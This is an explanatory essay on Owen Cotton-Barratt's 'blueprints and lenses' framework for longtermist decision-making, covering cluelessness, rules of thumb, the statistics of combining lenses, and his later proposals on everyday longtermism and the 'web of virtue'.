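# Owen Cotton-Barratt's "blueprints and lenses" for longtermist decisions

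## What problem were blueprints and lenses meant to solve?

Blueprints and lenses are terms for discussing how to make decisions with the distant future in mind. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed them in *Blueprints (& lenses) for longtermist decision-making*, a short post from 21 December 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do as much good as they can with their money and time. A blueprint is a set of principles for choosing actions, and a lens is a perspective for judging how good a blueprint is. Cotton-Barratt did not use the terms to rank careers or causes.

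At the time, Cotton-Barratt worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he ran the Research Scholars Programme, a two-year scheme that gave junior researchers room to explore. He explained in *AMA* (2020), an "ask me anything" thread he opened on the same forum that August, that much of his research concerned how people can make good decisions under deep uncertainty. The institute closed in April 2024, as Ough recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025).

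### A modest view and a strong one

Cotton-Barratt prefers to define longtermism as the view that people making decisions now should give significant weight to the effects of their choices on the very distant future. Someone can hold this view and still give a great deal of weight to family, promises, or people now alive. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) defend the much more demanding thesis that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. They define the far future as everything after some distant date, say a hundred years from the moment of decision.

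Their thesis has a version about value and a version about duty. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They also argue that people ought to choose such options, at least when the stakes are very high, no serious moral prohibition applies and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small.

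The argument relies on expected value, the average of the values an act a might lead to, weighted by the probability of each outcome o, or EV(a) = Σ p(o | a) × V(o). A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 lives has an expected value of five lives. Greaves and MacAskill take as their benchmark the insecticide-treated bednets that charities distribute against malaria, which save a life for roughly $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They compare this with research on making artificial intelligence safe. They suppose that the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe as bad as human extinction is at least 0.1% over the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would avert one in a hundred of those catastrophes. Each $100 of that spending then lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a trillion. If the expected number of future lives is a hundred trillion, their lowest estimate,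 that reduction is worth as much as saving 100 people, or 4,000 times the benefit of spending the $100 on nets. They concede that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figures.

Even if all of this is right, it doesn't tell a person how to make most everyday decisions. Greaves and MacAskill apply their thesis to choosing a career and to spending money that can go to any cause. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out how much of life lies outside that range. A transport minister has no power to give the transport budget to AI safety researchers, and someone choosing breakfast can't choose a nuclear arms treaty instead. Stretching the argument to cover such cases gives little guidance. A nutritious breakfast makes for a more productive day, which slightly raises economic growth, which presumably matters to the long run in some way. But Greaves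 and Tarsney also note that there are reasons to think faster growth is good for the far future and reasons to think it is bad, so a person could conclude that breakfast might matter and still not know which breakfast to choose.

Cotton-Barratt's modest definition, by contrast, covers every decision but gives no method for any of them. It doesn't specify how much is "significant" or how anyone can find out what the long-term effects are. He calls the definition "ostensibly action-guiding", then asks how he is supposed to apply it to his own decisions, or his friends to theirs, when the future is like a fog bank.

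### Following a job offer into the fog

Suppose a charity that distributes malaria nets offers a job to a woman who plans routes for a shipping firm. She knows both salaries, and she can guess how many more nets would reach villages if she ran the deliveries instead of the next candidate. With some rough probabilities, she could estimate the expected value of taking the job.

Then on her first morning she catches a different bus. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves traces the effects of such small changes, using the example of someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. Both of them reach every later point in their day at a slightly different time, so they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds, who in turn affect others. Some of these people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born.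 Everything that child and their descendants do is then partly a result of helping the old lady. A new job changes the timing of many more people's days than helping someone across the road once.

Greaves thinks such effects are unlikely to die away, because the number of people whose identity depends on the act grows with each generation. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had suggested that they fade like ripples on a pond. The good and bad effects will not simply cancel out either. If each consequence is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of consequences, reaching about 80 units after 10,000 consequences. So whichever job the woman takes, the effects she cannot foresee will very probably outweigh those she can.

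Expected value reasoning can resolve this problem. For any story in which accepting the job leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which declining it does. If she gives the two stories the same probability, they cancel out, and she can go back to comparing salaries and nets. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless. Her defence depends on a restricted principle of indifference (roughly, equal probabilities where the evidence is symmetrical), and she admits that nobody yet knows how to state the restriction for most of the cases that matter. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues in reply that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

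Greaves worries about the complex kind of cluelessness. Bed nets save children, who add to the population and later have children of their own, although lower child mortality also changes how many births families have. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population is good in the long run. Outside money for health care may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it, a concern Greaves takes from the writer Emily Clough. These effects may well be larger than the direct benefit to the child. Unlike the effects in the dictator stories, they push systematically in some direction, and no equally likely opposite effects cancel them. The cluelessness that matters for longtermists is this difficulty of telling whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad overall. Greaves says that an everyday decision, such as which job to accept, can have the same structure.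 She observes that most people make such choices without much distress, and thinks that anyone regularly paralysed by them would be suffering from something close to a pathology. She leaves open whether the unease of would-be donors to charity is just as excessive or has some deeper source.

Career choice is therefore both a decision for which strong longtermism is supposed to hold and one where people may be clueless. Greaves and MacAskill reply with the example of Adam, a graduate who can train as a development economist or as an AI safety researcher. They say that work on AI safety may fail, but that it would be too pessimistic to think it as likely to backfire as to succeed, and their argument needs only a lower limit on how much good the best option does. This reply may settle Adam's choice, but it does little for the woman with the shipping job, who has no such option, and it would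 not help Adam choose between two jobs in AI safety.

Her difficulty has two further sources, which call for different remedies. The first is what researchers who advise on long-range policy call deep uncertainty, when people cannot settle on the possible outcomes or on their probabilities. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) notes that such uncertainty is supposed to rule out representing the problem with probabilities, and without them the expected-value sum has no weights. The second is that outcomes are sometimes missing from the list. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who could hardly have known that helping along a scientific revolution was an option worth considering, and who might have backed the spread of Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. They answer that a rational person can add a catch-all entry for everything she has not thought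 of and act on the estimates she has. That is a fair defence of her rationality, but it does not improve her estimate for the catch-all.

The remaining source is her own bounded rationality, meaning that she has to decide with limited time, information and computing power, as every real person does. More evidence about fertility rates would reduce her uncertainty, but it would also give her more to read before Friday, when the charity wants an answer. Cotton-Barratt writes that longtermism "poses deep problems of bounded rationality", and he thinks the longtermist project has its best chance of succeeding only if people address them.

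### A standard is not a method

Since Jeremy Bentham's time, critics have complained that consequentialism, which judges acts by their consequences, seems to require impossible calculations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most consequentialists answer by separating a criterion of right from a decision procedure. The criterion settles which acts are right, whether or not anyone can tell in advance, and a decision procedure is the method a person uses to choose. Bentham wrote in 1789 that he did not expect people to run through his calculus of pleasures and pains before every moral judgement.

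The encyclopedia compares moral decisions with investing. An investor judges a stock by its total return, but the best way to get a good return may be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about individual stocks. Moral calculation can also do harm, because people make mistakes, some of them self-serving, and act on them. If this happens often enough, someone who cares only about good consequences has reason to follow a rule. The criterion of good consequences remains useful for deciding which rules to follow and when to revise them.

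Herbert Simon made a similar move in the study of bounded rationality. In 1978, he argued for studying how well people's procedures for choosing work, given human cognitive limits, as well as whether people choose appropriate actions (quoted in Thorstad 2022, *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*).

A longtermist can believe that far-future effects help determine whether the woman's choice is good, and still advise her not to try to estimate them. This is true even if the longtermist judges the choice by its expected value rather than its actual results, because the woman still could not come close to doing the full calculation. She needs something she can use by Friday. Cotton-Barratt accepts that anyone deciding on longtermist grounds will end up with heuristics, or rules of thumb, "implementable by a human mind on a reasonable timescale".

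Six months before Cotton-Barratt's post, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) similarly argued in *Heuristics for clueless agents* that rules of thumb are often the rational response to cluelessness. They were concerned with people who freeze because they cannot assess the long run, and with the burden of trying to assess it. They would let ordinary decision-makers simplify the possible long-term effects or even ignore them. Cotton-Barratt wanted rules of thumb for people who have decided not to ignore the long term, and those are harder to provide.

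In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker agrees that consequentialists should decide mainly by rules, but thinks this solution can be problematic because it prescribes rules for making decisions while denying them any part in what makes an act right. If the woman became convinced that breaking her rule would do more good, it would be unclear whether she should trust the rule or her calculation.

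The forum post *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* contains an objection that seems more damaging to longtermists in particular. People trust heuristics such as common-sense morality because these have tended to turn out well in cases they could observe, but it is unclear why that record should carry over to effects across thousands of years. The distinction between criterion and procedure doesn't resolve this. It allows longtermists to use rules of thumb but gives no reason to think that any given rule is a good one, and nobody will be around to check the results. Longtermists therefore have to compare rules in some other way, and Cotton-Barratt thought this was where their conversations were going wrong.

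### Arguing on different levels

Cotton-Barratt thought that plenty of existing discussion already dealt with the right topics: which nearer aims and heuristics are worth having, what a good overall set of principles would look like for people in different situations, and how to assess such a set. But these sometimes "get blurred together". Suppose the woman asks three friends about the charity's offer. One says that AI matters more than malaria, another that she should go wherever she can be most helpful to the people around her. The third distrusts any principle that would have sent a medieval follower on crusade. The third friend is talking about how to test principles and might well agree with either of the others about the job, though all three seem to disagree about it. Cotton-Barratt hoped that separate words for the levels would make such conversations easier, and perhaps help people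 think more clearly on their own.

He also preferred, "on the whole", that people discuss their rules openly instead of each working them out in private. The post gives little argument for this, but in the *AMA* thread a few months earlier Cotton-Barratt had considered the similar question of whether an organisation should write down its theory of change (its account of how its work will achieve its purpose). Writing it down helps people to coordinate and lets others criticise the reasoning and catch mistakes. The drawback is that the written version can easily be "dumber than your real internal sense of it", and people may then do better to follow the internal sense. He said he felt this drawback keenly, perhaps so much that he was less explicit than he should be, but he still favoured encouraging a lot of open discussion. When he invited readers of the December post to describe the principles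 they already used, he added that he had tried a couple of times to describe his own and was not yet satisfied with the result.

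## What are blueprints and lenses, and how do they work together?

The friend who told the shipping planner to go wherever she can be most helpful was giving her a blueprint, or at least part of one. Cotton-Barratt intends blueprints to produce good longtermist behaviour when boundedly rational people follow them. The word is slightly misleading, because these blueprints leave the choice of job or policy to the person, whereas an architect's blueprint fixes where every wall goes.

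Cotton-Barratt lists several blueprints, though he isn't a fan of all of them. One is to invest in having accurate views about the future and then do whatever those views predict will be best. Another is to maximise donations to a set of charities that evaluators have vetted. Others are to build support for longtermism, to look for the most likely causes of astronomical suffering and work against them, or to improve decision-making across society, particularly in places with leverage over the rest. Any of these can be combined with a constraint to behave in ways that common-sense morality regards as good. The most modest blueprint is to be helpful to people and try to end up working near things that might matter.

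The final entry is Cotton-Barratt's own implicit blueprint, the principles he actually uses when he wants to choose on longtermist grounds, which he "may not know how to codify explicitly". The planner may have one too. If she gives some thought to the distant future, turns down work she would be ashamed to describe to her mother and leans towards jobs that teach her something, those are her principles even if she has never written them down, and adopting a blueprint means amending the one she already has.

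Blueprints contain proxy goals, heuristics or both. A proxy goal is a nearer, more foreseeable aim that people pursue because they expect it to serve the long-term future. It should lie at least partly within their foresight horizon, which is how far ahead people can usefully predict effects. Cotton-Barratt's example is intellectual progress by 2040 on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. In 2040, people can check whether the field advanced, but not whether the advance will make the year 3000 better. A heuristic such as "be considerate" need not mention effects, so the planner can check only whether she followed it. Cotton-Barratt guesses that most people's implicit blueprints mix many proxy goals and heuristics.

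### Six lenses

Nobody can fully work out how good a blueprint or an action is. Cotton-Barratt therefore suggests using several lenses, each of which gives only partial, noisy information. He gives six examples.

The friend who distrusted any principle that would have sent a medieval follower on crusade was using the timeless lens, which consists of two questions. The first is whether the blueprint would have been good 50, 150 or 500 years ago. This helps catch principles that depend on the beliefs of the moment. The second is whether the blueprint would still be good if almost all of society tried to follow it, which helps catch principles that work only while few people use them.

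Three lenses keep the blueprint fixed and vary how well the person follows it. Under the optimistic lens, she does very well within the bounds of the advice. Under the pessimistic lens, she technically follows it but makes errors of judgement. Under the simplification lens, she follows a simpler version of it, as people tend to do with advice they heard at a party.

The maxipok lens takes its name from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's abbreviation of "maximise the probability of an OK outcome". It is for judging whether following a blueprint would reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The passing-the-buck lens is for judging whether following it would leave people in the future better equipped to act for the long-term good. The equipment Cotton-Barratt has in mind is motivation, material resources and knowledge.

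### Two blueprints compared

Cotton-Barratt did not run any blueprint through the lenses in the post. The verdicts in this table are an illustration and are not his.

| Lens | Maximise donations to vetted charities | Improve decision-making across society |
|---|---|---|
| Timeless | Mixed. In 1870 the money could have paid for clean water. In 1520 the vetters might have preferred masses for the dead. If everyone followed it, the charities would run out of good uses for the money. | Good. Fairer courts and better records would have helped in both years, and the blueprint still works if everyone follows it. |
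| Optimistic | Good, but the list sets the limit. A brilliant follower can only send more money. | Very good. A brilliant follower might change how a government prepares for pandemics. |
| Pessimistic | Fair. Most clumsy followers just give less, though one might cheat customers in order to give more. | Poor. A clumsy follower might mistake her own politics for good judgement, or make a cruel government more efficient. |
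| Simplification | Fair. "Give to charity" loses the vetting but does little harm. | Poor. "Get clever people into power" loses the point. |
| Maxipok | Depends on the list. Preventing pandemics would count for a lot, malaria nets for little. | Probably good, although a more capable state might also build dangerous weapons sooner. |
| Passing the buck | Modest. Recipients end up healthier and richer, but nobody gets much better at deciding. | Good. Later generations inherit better ways of working out what to do. |

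Better decision-making looks stronger under most of the lenses but weaker under the pessimistic and simplification lenses. Those two deserve extra weight if thousands of strangers will adopt the blueprint, since most of them won't be brilliant or careful. Someone choosing principles for herself and a few thoughtful colleagues could reasonably favor better decision-making.

The comparison also suggests ways to repair the blueprints. Adding the common-sense morality constraint rules out cheating customers and should discourage people from helping a cruel government. The donation blueprint's uncertain result under the maxipok lens shows that someone still needs to specify what the vetters are looking for.

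### Why judging principles might be easier

Cotton-Barratt asks why people who are deeply uncertain about how to choose actions would find it easier to choose between principles for choosing them. He thinks it is easier in some ways. The best blueprint probably varies less from person to person than the best action does, so people can spend far more time finding a good one than they could on any single decision. They can also involve more people and compare blueprints from several perspectives.

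Sharing principles could save a lot of work. If a thousand people each have five hours for a decision about a job, none of them will get very far alone. Together, they could put 5,000 hours into principles that they all use and can reuse for the next decision.

The premise about variation is easiest to believe for blueprints that give little specific guidance. "Form accurate views about the future, then act on them" suits nearly everyone, because the person deciding still has to do all the difficult work. A blueprint precise enough to determine whether the planner should take the charity's offer would probably be wrong for a civil servant or a student in debt. Cotton-Barratt allows for this when he calls for discussion of how good blueprints might vary between situations, but the more they vary, the fewer people can share the work on each one.

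Involving more people has a drawback that Cotton-Barratt doesn't discuss. If a thousand people follow one flawed blueprint, they will all make the same mistake, whereas people choosing on their own will make different mistakes, some of which offset each other. Using the timeless lens to consider what happens if everyone follows the blueprint offers some protection, provided that somebody spots the flaw.

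More time is valuable only if it leads to better judgements. More time plausibly helps people judge a blueprint's nearer effects, since they can study how earlier reforms or donations turned out. But however long they spend, they get no feedback on effects in a thousand years, whether they are judging principles or actions.

### Choosing the lenses

The same doubt arises one level up, because somebody has to decide which lenses to use and how much weight to give each. Cotton-Barratt asks whether this just moves the problem up a level, and all he can say is that things seem to get a bit easier with each step up. He thinks he can more or less recognise a reasonable lens, and guesses that his judgements would correlate reasonably well with those of other people who have spent a while on the question. He is open to discussing how to choose lenses but doesn't think this is a big enough part of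 the puzzle to need its own name.

This describes how the problem feels to someone who has thought about it, and it may be accurate. Every chain of justification has to stop somewhere. But agreement among people who have thought about a question for a while is weaker evidence if they did that thinking on the same forum, and a shared blind spot would also make choosing lenses feel easy.

Cotton-Barratt also notes that his six examples are not all the same type. The maxipok and passing-the-buck lenses look like questions about how well a blueprint would achieve a particular proxy goal, so he sees no clean line between what can be a lens and what can be a blueprint. Lenses can also be combined. For example, a timeless maxipok lens would test whether following the blueprint at various points in the past would have reduced existential risk. He suspects someone could work out a cleaner set of concepts.

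Because blueprints and lenses can blur together, evaluating one with the other may teach us little. For example, a blueprint that consists of reducing existential risk will look good under the maxipok lens. The optimistic, pessimistic and simplification lenses have the opposite weakness. Each involves imagining a certain kind of follower and judging how good the result would seem, but none supplies a standard of goodness. Users have to supply their own and will probably choose the same one each time, so six lenses can produce fewer than six independent assessments.

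### How much agreement is worth

Cotton-Barratt says people can have the most confidence in blueprints that look good under many lenses at once. A little statistics shows when that holds. Suppose each lens gives a score equal to the blueprint's true quality plus an error, that the errors average out to zero, and that each has variance s², a measure of how widely they scatter. Suppose too that any two errors have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The average score from n lenses then has an error variance of

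s² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

With six lenses whose errors are unrelated, the variance is about 0.17s², a sixth of the variance of a single lens. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.58s², so the six lenses reduce the variance less than two independent ones would. Adding more lenses would hardly help, because the variance can never fall below r × s², which here is half the variance of a single lens.

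A correlation that high would not be surprising if one person applied all six lenses in an afternoon, after deciding that she liked the blueprint. She could lower it by giving the lenses to different people, ideally people who disagree about a lot. For example, a historian could apply the timeless lens, and someone who has seen a large organisation distort advice could apply the simplification lens.

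Averaging does not remove an error that all the lenses share. If every lens overrates a blueprint by ten points, so does the average. Suppose the medieval longtermists who backed the spread of Christianity had assessed that blueprint through several lenses. Their ratings could have agreed almost perfectly. They would have thought the blueprint good for any earlier century and better still if everyone followed it. They could also have expected it to leave their descendants better motivated, and they might have thought even clumsy missionary work better than none.

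The formula is slightly unfair to Cotton-Barratt because some of his lenses measure different quantities. A blueprint that looks good under both the optimistic and the pessimistic lens doesn't depend much on the skill of the person following it, which is useful to know even if the same person made both judgements.

### Outcomes nobody has imagined

The most serious threat to agreement among lenses is an argument about unawareness that Anthony DiGiovanni developed in a series of forum posts in 2025. *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument* (DiGiovanni, 2026) condenses it into three premises. First, to prefer one action to another for the sake of everyone affected, a person needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. Second, she has no such reason if her understanding of the consequences is too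 coarse. Third, everyone's understanding is too coarse, because people can picture many outcomes only vaguely and have not thought of some at all. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial concern for consequences never justifies preferring one action to another, though other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people.

DiGiovanni disputes the assumption that unimagined outcomes are as likely to be good as bad and so cancel out. He argues that discovering a new possibility should change what a person expects of the ones still undiscovered, which upsets the balance. People also tend to think of possibilities they find interesting, so the ones they have in mind are not a fair sample. He adds that effective altruists have a record of discovering considerations that made a project that seemed good seem bad, or the reverse.

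Evaluating blueprints instead of actions doesn't avoid these problems. An outcome that nobody has thought of is missing under all six lenses, so averaging them can't remove the error. Even if the lenses' errors were uncorrelated, the formula would still assume that each lens tracks a blueprint's true quality at least faintly. DiGiovanni replies to Thorstad and Mogensen's defense of heuristics that someone who relies on a heuristic still has to explain why it tracks the consequences. A defender of lenses needs the same explanation. The timeless lens comes closest to providing one because it draws on experience, but that experience covers centuries at most, so the doubt in *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* about longer spans remains.

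Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher, thinks this asks too much. In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), he distinguishes finding a question very hard from being clueless about it. Cluelessness in the philosophical sense implies that nobody could realistically form a reasonable expectation about the answer, however carefully they investigated, which he considers an extremely strong claim. He is more confident that starting a nuclear war can be expected to be bad for everyone than that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true. He also proposes a principle he calls value correlation, which says that actions that look good in the short run are more likely to be good than bad in the long run, with plenty of exceptions.

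If value correlation is true, a blueprint that does visible good even when people carry it out clumsily has a better than even chance of doing good later, so lenses have something to detect. But Chappell offers the principle as common sense and does not derive it from anything firmer. A commenter imagined an "Anti-Richard" who judges nuclear war to be good, perhaps because the survivors would be more peaceful, and asked why anyone should trust Chappell's gut feeling over Anti-Richard's. Chappell replied that people can ask the same about any philosophical question, including why they should expect the future to resemble the past, and that at some point they have to look at the competing claims and judge. That is a fair answer to a demand for proof, but it doesn't establish how strong the correlation is over a thousand years, and if it is very weak, lenses have very little to detect.

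*The Learning Trap* (2026) also argues that choosing principles can be easier, but for a reason Cotton-Barratt didn't give. The forum user dan.pandori published the essay, and Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote all of it and designed and ran its simulations. In one of its models, a person can stay in a familiar field that yields one unit of value per step, or try an unfamiliar one. If the unfamiliar field is favourable, it yields two units per step. If it is harmful, she loses 50 units once and returns to the familiar field. Over 10 steps, trying the unfamiliar field is worthwhile only if the chance that it is favourable exceeds 0.84. That threshold drops to 0.34 over 100 steps and 0.09 over 500.

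Suppose she can say only that the chance is between 0.15 and 0.9. Over 10 steps, she can't rank the two policies, because the threshold falls inside her range. Over 500 steps, she can rank them without choosing a single probability, because "explore, then adapt" does better at every probability in the range. A blueprint is a policy in this sense, and a blueprint that has people learn as they go may be easier to defend than any single act it leads to.

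DiGiovanni answered that nobody knows how many steps there are, and that exploring reveals some new considerations, but she would need to find every one that could turn a good verdict into a bad one. Another model in the essay supports part of his case: in 200,000 simulated one-off decisions with balanced evidence and no feedback, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. Judging a blueprint by its effects in the year 3000 looks more like that model than like the one with 500 steps. The argument for exploring is therefore stronger for blueprints whose followers can see within their own lifetimes whether they are learning anything useful.

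The dispute was still open in August 2026, when the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) reported in *Results* that the competition drew 76 essays, and that the judges withheld a special prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so the verdict was not entirely neutral.

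Two of the prize-winning essays nevertheless suggest what someone with several imperfect perspectives can do. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected to a rule on which one option beats another only if every reasonable set of probabilities favours it, because a single exception is then enough to block the verdict. He proposed measuring degrees of preference instead. One of his formulas takes each option's range of expected values and divides the distance between the two midpoints by the sum of the two half-widths. If one option ranges from −1 to 5 and another from −3 to 3, the midpoints are 2 and 0 and each half-width is 3, so the degree of preference for the first is 2/6, or about 0.33. Jesse Clifton, another judge, doubted that anyone could specify the ends of such ranges precisely enough to use them.

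Elliott Thornley, who won first prize, looked for options to eliminate. If an option isn't best on any of the probability estimates a person considers reasonable, then under standard assumptions some random choice among the other options has a higher expected value on every estimate. That gives her a reason to reject the option even if she can't rank the others. Lenses are not probability estimates, but people could use them similarly, to discard blueprints that do badly through every lens without ranking the rest. Clifton found the argument neat but didn't think that avoiding elimination counted for much in an option's favor. He noted that staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice on one estimate and a terrible one on another.

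## What guidance did Cotton-Barratt derive, and does it hold up?

In early 2021, Cotton-Barratt recommended a blueprint of his own in a forum post on everyday longtermism. He had wondered on and off for a year or two what longtermism implies people should do in ordinary situations. He grouped his thinking from this period under the title *Everyday Longermism* [sic].

Cotton-Barratt wanted everyday guidance partly because he thought longtermism might have millions or tens of millions of supporters within 10 to 30 years, and most of them would need advice that fits ordinary life. People also take up a philosophy more readily if they can practise it daily and see who else does. More speculatively, he thought the best remaining opportunities might be small. If many people are looking for ways to do good, they will find and use the large opportunities, but nobody has much reason to search systematically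 for ones that take an afternoon. He expected everyday guidance to matter little over the next decade or two and much more after that.

Cotton-Barratt wanted a proxy goal that is good in expectation for the long-term future and broad enough to apply to many decisions. It should still be good to aim for if someone gets it slightly wrong or the world changes a little. It should also resemble the goals that make sense in high-stakes work, so that everyday choices are practice for larger ones.

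Cotton-Barratt felt best about the proxy goal of improving decision-making, with more weight on bigger improvements and more important decision-makers. He considered a decision good if it aims at good things and pursues them competently. His examples include Bob, a primary school teacher who helps children see themselves as moral actors and rewards clear thinking. Another example, Elmo, gives dinner parties where he is curious about his guests' opinions, especially on how the world may change over the coming decades, and pushes back warmly when something doesn't make sense to him.

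The shipping planner could follow this advice in either job, for example by asking why a delivery target exists or by making it easier for a junior colleague to report a mistake. So the advice gives her little help in choosing between the jobs.

### Why keep ordinary morality?

Cotton-Barratt added the constraint that people pursuing the goal should follow the general precepts of commonsense morality, such as being reliable and not misleading people. He gave three reasons. The first, which he labelled speculative, is that societies have kept the moral rules that served them well. If someone could run the same process while magically observing effects on the distant future, he expects that it would select many of the same rules, because selfishness and corruption do damage in both the short and long term. This argument is plausible for honesty but less reassuring about how to treat outsiders,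 since a rule can benefit the society that holds it at other people's expense.

The next reason is safety. Cotton-Barratt treats being virtuous and being strategic as separate dimensions. Strategic people move into work with more leverage, which magnifies whatever they do, including harm. He would therefore like longtermism to make people decent before it makes them strategic. The last reason is that people with good intentions give up little by being honest, while people who are mainly out for themselves give up a lot, so honest conduct is a hard-to-fake sign of good intentions. He said this reason alone would be unlikely to justify the constraint.

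### Would the teacher do better to donate?

One commenter liked the post but doubted its examples. The commenter argued that in a world with 5 million longtermists, a typical teacher would do more good by donating more, and more effectively, than by trying to shape pupils' moral outlook. The commenter had worked as a teacher and thought lasting effects of that kind were very hard to achieve. The commenter added that praise for small virtuous acts might lead people to feel they had done their share.

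Cotton-Barratt replied that guidance for everyday situations will inevitably cover activities that are not the most valuable available. For each activity, he then guessed how much longtermists would have to spend each year before it did as much good as donating, for the same effort. The best uses of money are funded first, so an extra dollar achieves less as total spending grows. A low spending threshold therefore means the activity is valuable.

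His lowest threshold, $1–10 billion a year, was for Clara, a manager in the technology industry who encourages her team to do things properly instead of chasing short-term results. The threshold was $10–100 billion for Diya, a science journalist who explains what people do and don't understand about the future, and $100 billion to $1 trillion for Bob and for Alice, who votes for a politician whose character she trusts. He found Elmo harder to judge because Elmo's dinners partly serve to win support for longtermism, and the value of that also falls as spending grows. Cotton-Barratt called the numbers "super crude" and said he might well disagree with them if he tried again. They also leave out the value of practising longtermist judgement.

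Taken at face value, the figures support the critic about Bob. Another commenter imagined donors in rich countries who earn about $30,000 a year and give away a tenth. Five million of them would give $15 billion a year, enough to make Clara's efforts competitive and to reach Diya's range, but far too little for Bob's. Even 30 million would give only $90 billion. The same commenter thought that climate change alone could absorb $1 trillion a year, so good uses for money would not run out soon.

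But the comparison matters only when the two activities compete. Bob already teaches, and rewarding clear thinking in class does little to reduce his donations. The critic partly accepted this view after realising that Cotton-Barratt was asking what anyone could do in everyday situations, perhaps alongside more effective work. However, the examples mislead if Bob takes up teaching for the sake of the distant future, or thinks it excuses him from giving.

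Another commenter objected to the goal itself. They warned that voters who look for character may elect politicians who merely seem reliable, and that people who learn a few decision-making skills may become overconfident and make worse decisions than before. The commenter thought narrower goals, such as abolishing factory farming, were less likely to turn into false proxies because they include the end itself, so freeing half the animals would plainly achieve half the goal.

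This is a good argument about robustness, but it conflicts with Cotton-Barratt's wish for breadth, because factory farming has no bearing on most of what the planner does at work. A narrow goal also fails badly if it is the wrong goal, as the medieval longtermists' goal of spreading Christianity might have been. Cotton-Barratt can exclude decisions with bad aims from his definition of good decisions, but the more he adds to the definition, the harder it is for Bob to tell whether he is succeeding.

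### The web of virtue

Cotton-Barratt used the framework most clearly in another post, where he argued for what he called the web of virtue. He wanted a strategy more specific than "maximise expected value" and more general than "work on AI safety". He said that, in the terms he had since introduced, he wanted a blueprint that would look good under the timeless lens.

He first assumed that most of what matters about people's actions, in expectation, is their effect on the long-term future. His second assumption, which he called cluefulness, was that people can reasonably guess the broad direction of some effects, even though precise predictions are nearly impossible. He also assumed that most of anyone's expected impact passes through critical junctures, moments that could go several ways and whose outcome changes the course of the future. Examples would be the development of a technology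 that might cause human extinction and the writing of a constitution for people who later settle other planets.

Nobody can say exactly when a critical juncture will come or what it will require, but Cotton-Barratt argued that the virtues of the people and institutions involved still predict a good outcome. He used "virtues" in the old, broad sense of good properties. Most people will never face a critical juncture, so they can help only by encouraging these virtues in others, who may pass them on to someone who will face one. He also assumed that people dislike hypocrites, so anyone who wants to spread a virtue should practise it. He concluded that most people should cultivate the key virtues in themselves and others, with some extra attention to people likely to be nearer to critical junctures.

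Cotton-Barratt identified the virtues by asking how a juncture could go wrong. The people in charge might not see a bad outcome coming, either because nobody foresaw it or because the warning never reached them. They might know but not care enough, or care more about something else, such as winning a power struggle. Or they might care but lack the competence to prevent it. Farsightedness would help people foresee bad outcomes, while curiosity and protection for whistleblowers would help warnings reach the people in charge. Altruism, integrity and cooperativeness relate to motives. People far from a juncture can also help by working out in advance what might go wrong, which he compared to building lighthouses.

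The weakest assumption is that virtues are the best available predictor. Cotton-Barratt said he adopted it because he had found nothing better after years of thinking about the question, and he acknowledged that a better predictor might exist. His method also favours virtues from the start, because it sorts failures by what the people involved knew, wanted and could do. Suppose two honest, capable governments each fear that the other will deploy a dangerous weapon first. How much time they have and whether either can inspect the other's laboratories may predict the outcome better than their characters do.

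The assumption about junctures is safer, because Cotton-Barratt told sceptics that they could broaden the definition of "critical" until the claim seemed true. But if they broaden it far enough, the advice to favour people near critical junctures no longer helps decide whom to favour.

A commenter pointed out that the argument closely resembles COM-B, an established model in which behaviour depends on capability, opportunity and motivation. The commenter matched these to being competent, knowing about the problem and caring enough to solve it. COM-B comes with tested tools for changing behaviour, and the commenter complained that Oxford's longtermist researchers often derived basic policy ideas from scratch, sometimes producing a worse version. The match is imperfect for opportunity, which is where Cotton-Barratt's argument most needs help. In COM-B, opportunity covers a person's physical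 and social surroundings, so someone applying the model would consider the inspections and the time pressure as well as the governments' characters.

The argument also depends on virtues spreading through the web. Suppose each person who practises a virtue leads r others to take it up, on average. One person's example then reaches rⁿ people at the nth remove. If r is 0.5, the example wins at most one convert in total, however long the chain. If r is 1.2, it reaches about six people at the tenth remove alone. The assumption about hypocrisy implies that practising what one preaches raises r, but not that r exceeds 1. Most people would need a long chain to reach an important decision-maker, though someone who works beside one needs only a short chain.

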